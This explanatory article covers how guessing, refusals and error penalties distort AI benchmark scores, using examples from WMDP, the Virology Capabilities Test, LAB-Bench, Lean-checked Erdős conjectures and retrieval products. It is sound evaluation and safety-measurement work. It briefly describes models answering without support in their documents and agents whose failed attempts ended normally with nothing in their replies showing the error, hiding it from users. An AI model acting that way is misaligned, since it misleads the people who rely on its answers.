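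Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of lucky guesses, which tend to average out, but does less to reduce the effect of skill at exploiting answer options. That skill can raise a model's score on every multiple-choice test and so be mistaken for a capability. Including tests without answer options would help separate it from knowledge.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A blind guess almost never succeeds on tests of coding, harder mathematics, or agents (models that carry out tasks by using software). Answers in the AIME, a school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. SWE-bench Pro, on which Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, requires working changes to real software.

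Luck still plays a part, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers use "pass@k" for success in at least one of k attempts and "pass^k" for success in all k. If a model has a probability p of completing a task, these have probabilities of

1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k.

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. A model with a 95% chance on each attempt has a 36% chance of solving it all 20 times.

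*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks the model has any chance of solving. This makes pass@k at large k useless for multiple-choice questions, as the previous section explained, but it is more meaningful on tasks where blind guesses fail.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had 18 models try each of 507 business tasks 20 times. The tasks included refunding part of an order and updating an insurance claim, and programs checked whether the models had made the right changes to the company's records and no others. Kimi-K3 completed 57.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 93.9% at least once and 17.6% every time. Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% on an average attempt and 47.5% every time, so its lead over Kimi-K3 was 9 points on an average attempt and 30 points when every attempt had to succeed.

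Kimi-K3's 93.9% is good evidence that it can find a way to complete most of these tasks, since random changes to a database would hardly ever pass the checks. But we can't infer much from this score about whether someone can rely on the model.

Even 20 attempts at a task leave some doubt about a model's chance of success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a run of failures or successes doesn't prove that the probability of success is zero or one. A model with a 14% chance of success on each attempt would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

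### What a reliable checker changes

One success in many attempts is most useful when a checker can identify it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models 68 unproved conjectures collected from the work and interests of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If they had only needed to answer "true" or "false", blind guessing would have got about half right.

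With a budget of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and the other models resolved none. A two-question lead on a multiple-choice test could come from lucky guesses, but this lead consists of two new theorems.

In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more conjectures. It succeeded in all six attempts at one conjecture but in only one of three attempts at two others, and all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures failed. The total cost was more than $220,000. The failures don't make the five results less reliable, because the checker accepts only a complete proof of the exact statement. A result could still be wrong if the checking software has an error or the conjecture was translated incorrectly into Lean.

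The failures do matter for claims about how often a model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes and not its failures, which leaves the success rate unknown. The success rate also depends on the choice of problems. GPT-5.5 resolved none of the 68 conjectures but 26% of the 492 in *OEIS Open* (2026), a set of conjectures about number sequences that also requires proofs in Lean.

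Without a checker, people have to pick out the right answers themselves. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that when Google DeepMind had 200 of its AI's candidate solutions to Erdős problems graded, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct", so the graders read about 15 candidates for each correct one.

Wrong attempts can do more damage when a model acts on its answers. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts at the business tasks ended normally after valid changes to the records, so it was hard to tell from the model's reply that anything was wrong. A company that had Kimi-K3 try each task once would have about 43 failures per 100 tasks to find and repair. Trying again might not help, because the next attempt would start from records the last one had changed. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by resetting the records before every attempt.

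## What do corrected scores mean for claims about safety?

Developers use low benchmark scores as evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons, and high scores as evidence that a model is reliable enough to use. Subtracting guesses lowers the score in both cases, which makes the first safety claim look stronger and the second weaker.

Suppose a model correctly answers 40 of 100 four-option questions about hazardous biology. The standard correction lowers this score to 20. But a model that knew none of the answers could also average 40 by ruling out two wrong options on 60 questions and then guessing on all 100. Someone able to test both remaining options would find the right answer to all 60. The corrected score of 20 therefore understates how much such a model could help with misuse.

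A claim of reliability can err in the other direction, by overstating what a model knows. Model A from the first section gets 70 questions right because it knows 60 answers and guesses another 10 correctly. When users ask the same questions without listing four options, it will lose most of those 10 points and, unless it declines to answer, give nearly 40 wrong answers. A cautious tester would therefore use a high estimate of what a model knows when judging danger and a low one when judging reliability.

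### WMDP and scores close to chance

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) covers knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Its questions test knowledge that is close to dangerous information or leads up to it, to avoid publishing the dangerous information itself. Every question has four options, so the chance level is 25%. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) gives a total of 3,668, with 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security.

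Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They don't treat a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. Their scoring uses whichever of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability, so the model cannot decline to answer.

WMDP also tests unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. The table shows scores for two models before and after unlearning, with the standard correction added.

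| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Corrected before | Corrected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, biosecurity | 65.5% | 29.3% | 54.0% | 5.7% |
| Zephyr 7B, cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 23.9% | −0.1% |
| Yi 34B, biosecurity | 76.3% | 30.9% | 68.4% | 7.9% |
| Yi 34B, cybersecurity | 45.8% | 29.2% | 27.7% | 5.6% |

Three of the four results after unlearning are clearly above chance, though Li and colleagues describe them as nearly random. Random guessing on 1,273 questions gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so a score of 29.3% is about 3.5 standard errors above the expected 25%. A model that could narrow 17% of the questions to two options, but otherwise had to guess, would get the same score. Hints in the answer options could also explain it.

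The researchers also trained probes on the altered models' internal activity, and the probes identified the right answers only slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that unlearning did more than keep the knowledge out of the models' answers.

Later work on unlearning often treats 25% as the target. *SHRED* (2026) questions this, because many WMDP questions draw on knowledge outside the texts used for unlearning. Only 46% of the right answers on cybersecurity shared a long keyword with those texts, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model could therefore forget the texts completely and still score above chance. The unlearning method would have worked, but the result wouldn't support a claim that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

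A model with no relevant information can't consistently avoid the right options. A score reliably below chance is therefore evidence of knowledge, once testers have ruled out refusals, formatting errors and misleading distractors.

### All-or-nothing marking in the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about how to solve practical problems in virology experiments. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio created it with questions from 68 experts and removed any questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. In the multiple-response format, each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would, on average, get one in 16 questions right if they had four statements each, and one in 1,024 if they had ten.

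The table combines results from SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, its April 2026 pre-release test of GPT-5.5 and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The Beam report used only the questions without images from a version released in July 2026, which has 279 questions in all. The experts in the first row answered questions in their own specialities.

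| Questions | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, 322 questions | 22.1% | o3 43.8%, GPT-5.5 52.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol about 54% |
| July 2026 version, 107 questions without images | 21.1% | Beam 52%, GLM-5.2 56.4% |

Blind guessing can explain very little of these scores, but all-or-nothing marking hides partial knowledge. Suppose every question had seven statements and mistakes were independent. Someone who judged 80% of the statements correctly would get 21% of the questions right, about the same as the experts. Someone who judged 91% correctly would get 52%. A model that scored only 10% could still be right about 72% of the statements, which might be enough to help a person who can check its advice. Testers who want to show that a model lacks this knowledge should therefore also report the share of statements it judged correctly and compare that with the 50% expected from random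 guessing.

Errors in the answer key can also make scores understate what models know. The key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with it. If the models were right in some of these cases, their scores are too low.

### LAB-Bench and the option to decline

LAB-Bench (Language Agent Biology Benchmark) tests ordinary research skills such as finding information in databases and correcting laboratory protocols. It isn't specifically about hazards, but Anthropic used it in 2025 to help assess biological risk from Claude Opus 4. The questions are multiple choice, and models may decline to answer. Testers report coverage (the share of questions answered), precision (the share of those answers that are right) and accuracy (coverage multiplied by precision).

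*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) gives results for four of the benchmark's eight categories. The table shows the averages, with the share of wrong answers added.

| Test-taker | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 88% | 83% | 73% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 58% | 51% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 49% | 35% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 60% | 35% | 22% |

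GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same accuracy, but GPT-4o gave many more wrong answers. GPT-5.4 got far more questions right than GPT-4o and about as many wrong, so its higher accuracy came from declining less and being right more often when it answered.

Low coverage can make a model look more ignorant than it is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the database questions was 13%, but it answered only a quarter of them and got about half of those right. Asking for its best guess on the rest would give a better estimate of what it knew. Precision, the share of attempted answers that are correct, also has a chance level, because a model that answers at random is sometimes right.

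*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes the original benchmark's multiple-choice format as a concession that made marking easier. By the time the new version came out, models had come close to the maximum score or beaten people on some parts of the original. The new version has 1,912 tasks, most with free answers, and models' accuracy was 26–46% lower. Losing the chance to guess explains only part of this drop, since many of the new tasks also require a model to find a paper or read a file.

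### Refusing is different from not knowing

A model may decline a question about a dangerous virus because it doesn't know the answer or because its developer trained it not to help. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that testers should score these two cases separately, because counting safety refusals as admissions of ignorance would distort a measure of capability.

SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much refusals can affect a score. OpenAI supplied the version it planned to release and another without learned refusals. On one computer-based biosecurity task, the release version refused outright, while the other succeeded in the large majority of attempts. A score of zero for the release version would be evidence that the safeguard worked in that test, but it would not show whether the model had the knowledge, which matters if someone gets around the safeguard.

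Leaving refusals out of the score creates a different problem, because the score can then rest on few answers. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and almost never refused. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better on those it answered. If a model answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 7 right, its score is 7% with refusals counted as wrong and 70% with refusals left out. The second figure has a standard error of about 14 points, and the 10 questions it answered may be easier than the rest.

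A refusal can also contain useful information. In another of SecureBio's tasks, GPT-5.5 refused completely or partly in 23% of attempts, but it usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. A program that only looked for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would count these as successful refusals. Graders therefore have to record both whether the model refused and what its reply contains.

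With some products, the answer may not come from the model named in the test. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explained that Claude Fable 5 passes requests to Claude Opus 5 when they concern virology or other subjects with both helpful and harmful uses. Anthropic describes the two forms of the next release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as the same model with different safeguards, so a low biology score for Fable 5.1 would not mean that Mythos 5.1 lacked the knowledge.

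### What developers report

Developers publish results like these in the system cards or technical reports that accompany new models. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes the VCT. To interpret a score on such a test, a reader needs the chance level, the margin of error, and separate counts of wrong answers, admissions of ignorance and refusals.

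The Beam report gives some of this. Reflection AI ran each test three times and compared the results with experts' scores. It also corrected for models that had copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, so that their clear answers weren't treated as missing. But the report's discussion of the VCT gives no chance level or confidence interval, and its marking counts refusals and admissions of ignorance as wrong.

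On World-Class Biology, a set of 96 free-answer questions, Reflection AI does report refusals separately. Beam refused 4.9% of the questions. Excluding refusals instead of counting them as wrong raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8% and moved it from eighth to sixth among 13 models.

SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, based on at least ten runs. A margin this small can only describe how much the score varies when the model repeats the same test. If the 322 questions are treated as a sample of all the practical questions a virologist might ask, the standard error could be as large as 2.8 points. For the 107 questions that Beam answered, it could be 4.8 points. A claim about virology knowledge in general needs to account for this larger sampling error.

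### Equal accuracy and unequal errors

A claim of reliability depends as much on the number of wrong answers as on the number of right ones. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two systems that each answer 80 of 100 test questions correctly. System X gets 5 wrong and declines to answer 15, while system Y gets the other 20 wrong.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
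| Right when it answers | 94% | 80% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 75 | 60 |
| Score with a penalty of 4 | 60 | 0 |

With a penalty of 4, a system needs to be right more than 80% of the time to gain from answering. System Y is right exactly 80% of the time, so it is worth no more than a system that always declines. If the questions have four options, both systems have an accuracy of 73.3 after correction for guessing, so the corrected scores do not show the difference between them.

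The heavier penalty suits a hospital where staff act on the answers without checking them, because system Y would expose patients to four times as many errors.

### Three retrieval products with a penalty of 4

Companies often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three such products in August 2026, along with a model that had no documents. Each answered 1,000 short factual questions three times. A wrong answer lost 4 points, but the researchers didn't tell the systems about the penalty, because they wanted to measure how the products normally behave.

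The documents turned out to lack the answers to 18 of the questions. The researchers kept these questions to test whether a product would answer without support. They deducted 4 points for any answer to them, even a correct one.

| System | Accuracy | Declined | Right when it answered | Answered without support in the documents | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22% | 86 |
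| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98% | 79 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 17% | 77 |
| No documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | Not applicable | −193 |

Gemini had the highest accuracy but came second on the penalised score. The difference between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai was not statistically significant. All three products were about equally accurate when they answered but differed much more in how often they declined.

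Deducting points for correct answers greatly affected the ranking. On the 18 unsupported questions, Gemini answered in 53 of 54 attempts and was right in 33. The next table compares the published scores with scores that give ordinary credit for those correct answers.

| Penalty | OpenAI, published → recalculated | Gemini, published → recalculated | CustomGPT.ai, published → recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
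| 1 | 92.5 → 92.9 | 91.6 → 93.8 | 84.0 → 84.4 |
| 4 | 86.2 → 87.2 | 79.3 → 84.8 | 76.7 → 77.7 |
| 9 | 75.7 → 77.7 | 58.8 → 69.8 | 64.5 → 66.5 |

In the published scores, OpenAI's product leads at every penalty and Gemini falls to third at a penalty of 9. With ordinary credit, Gemini leads at a penalty of 1 and stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai at every penalty. The published ranking therefore combines two kinds of reliability, avoiding false answers and staying within the documents.

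A company that wants answers only from its own contracts or medical records can reasonably require a product to stay within those documents. A model can't have learned private facts in training, so Do Rosario and colleagues expect a product that always answers to invent them, though they didn't test this. They disclose that they work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product came third, and that only the other two products received their instruction to decline when the documents lacked an answer.

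### What each method adds to a safety claim

The methods for separating guesses from knowledge contribute differently to the two kinds of claim.

| Method | Claim that dangerous knowledge is missing | Claim of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for guessing | Can dismiss informed guesses as luck, so the uncorrected score is needed too | Removes the expected gain from blind guesses |
| Removing the options | Can miss answers that the model would recognise in a list | Is closer to how people ask questions |
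| Item response theory | Can discount a rare success on a hard question, which may be the one that matters | Gives less credit for successes that look lucky |
| Confidence and elimination | Can reveal partial knowledge if the model cooperates | Tests whether users can trust stated confidence |
| Error penalties | Add little, because declining can hide knowledge | Show whether right answers outweigh errors at a chosen cost |
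| Repeated questions | One success in many attempts may be enough to cause concern | Success has to be consistent |

None of these methods shows whether a model's help makes it easier for people to do something dangerous. Researchers study that in uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. A beginner may be unable to follow good advice, and an expert may benefit from a model that is often wrong. Reflection AI states that the VCT does not measure how much a model improves a user's laboratory work.

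Developers have sometimes acted before this question was settled. In 2025, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 with uplift trials and tests by outside experts as well as question sets. It could not rule out that the model would give significant help with biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a similar decision to treat that product as highly capable in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it was.

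Claims that a model is reliable also need evidence from the setting where people will use it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.
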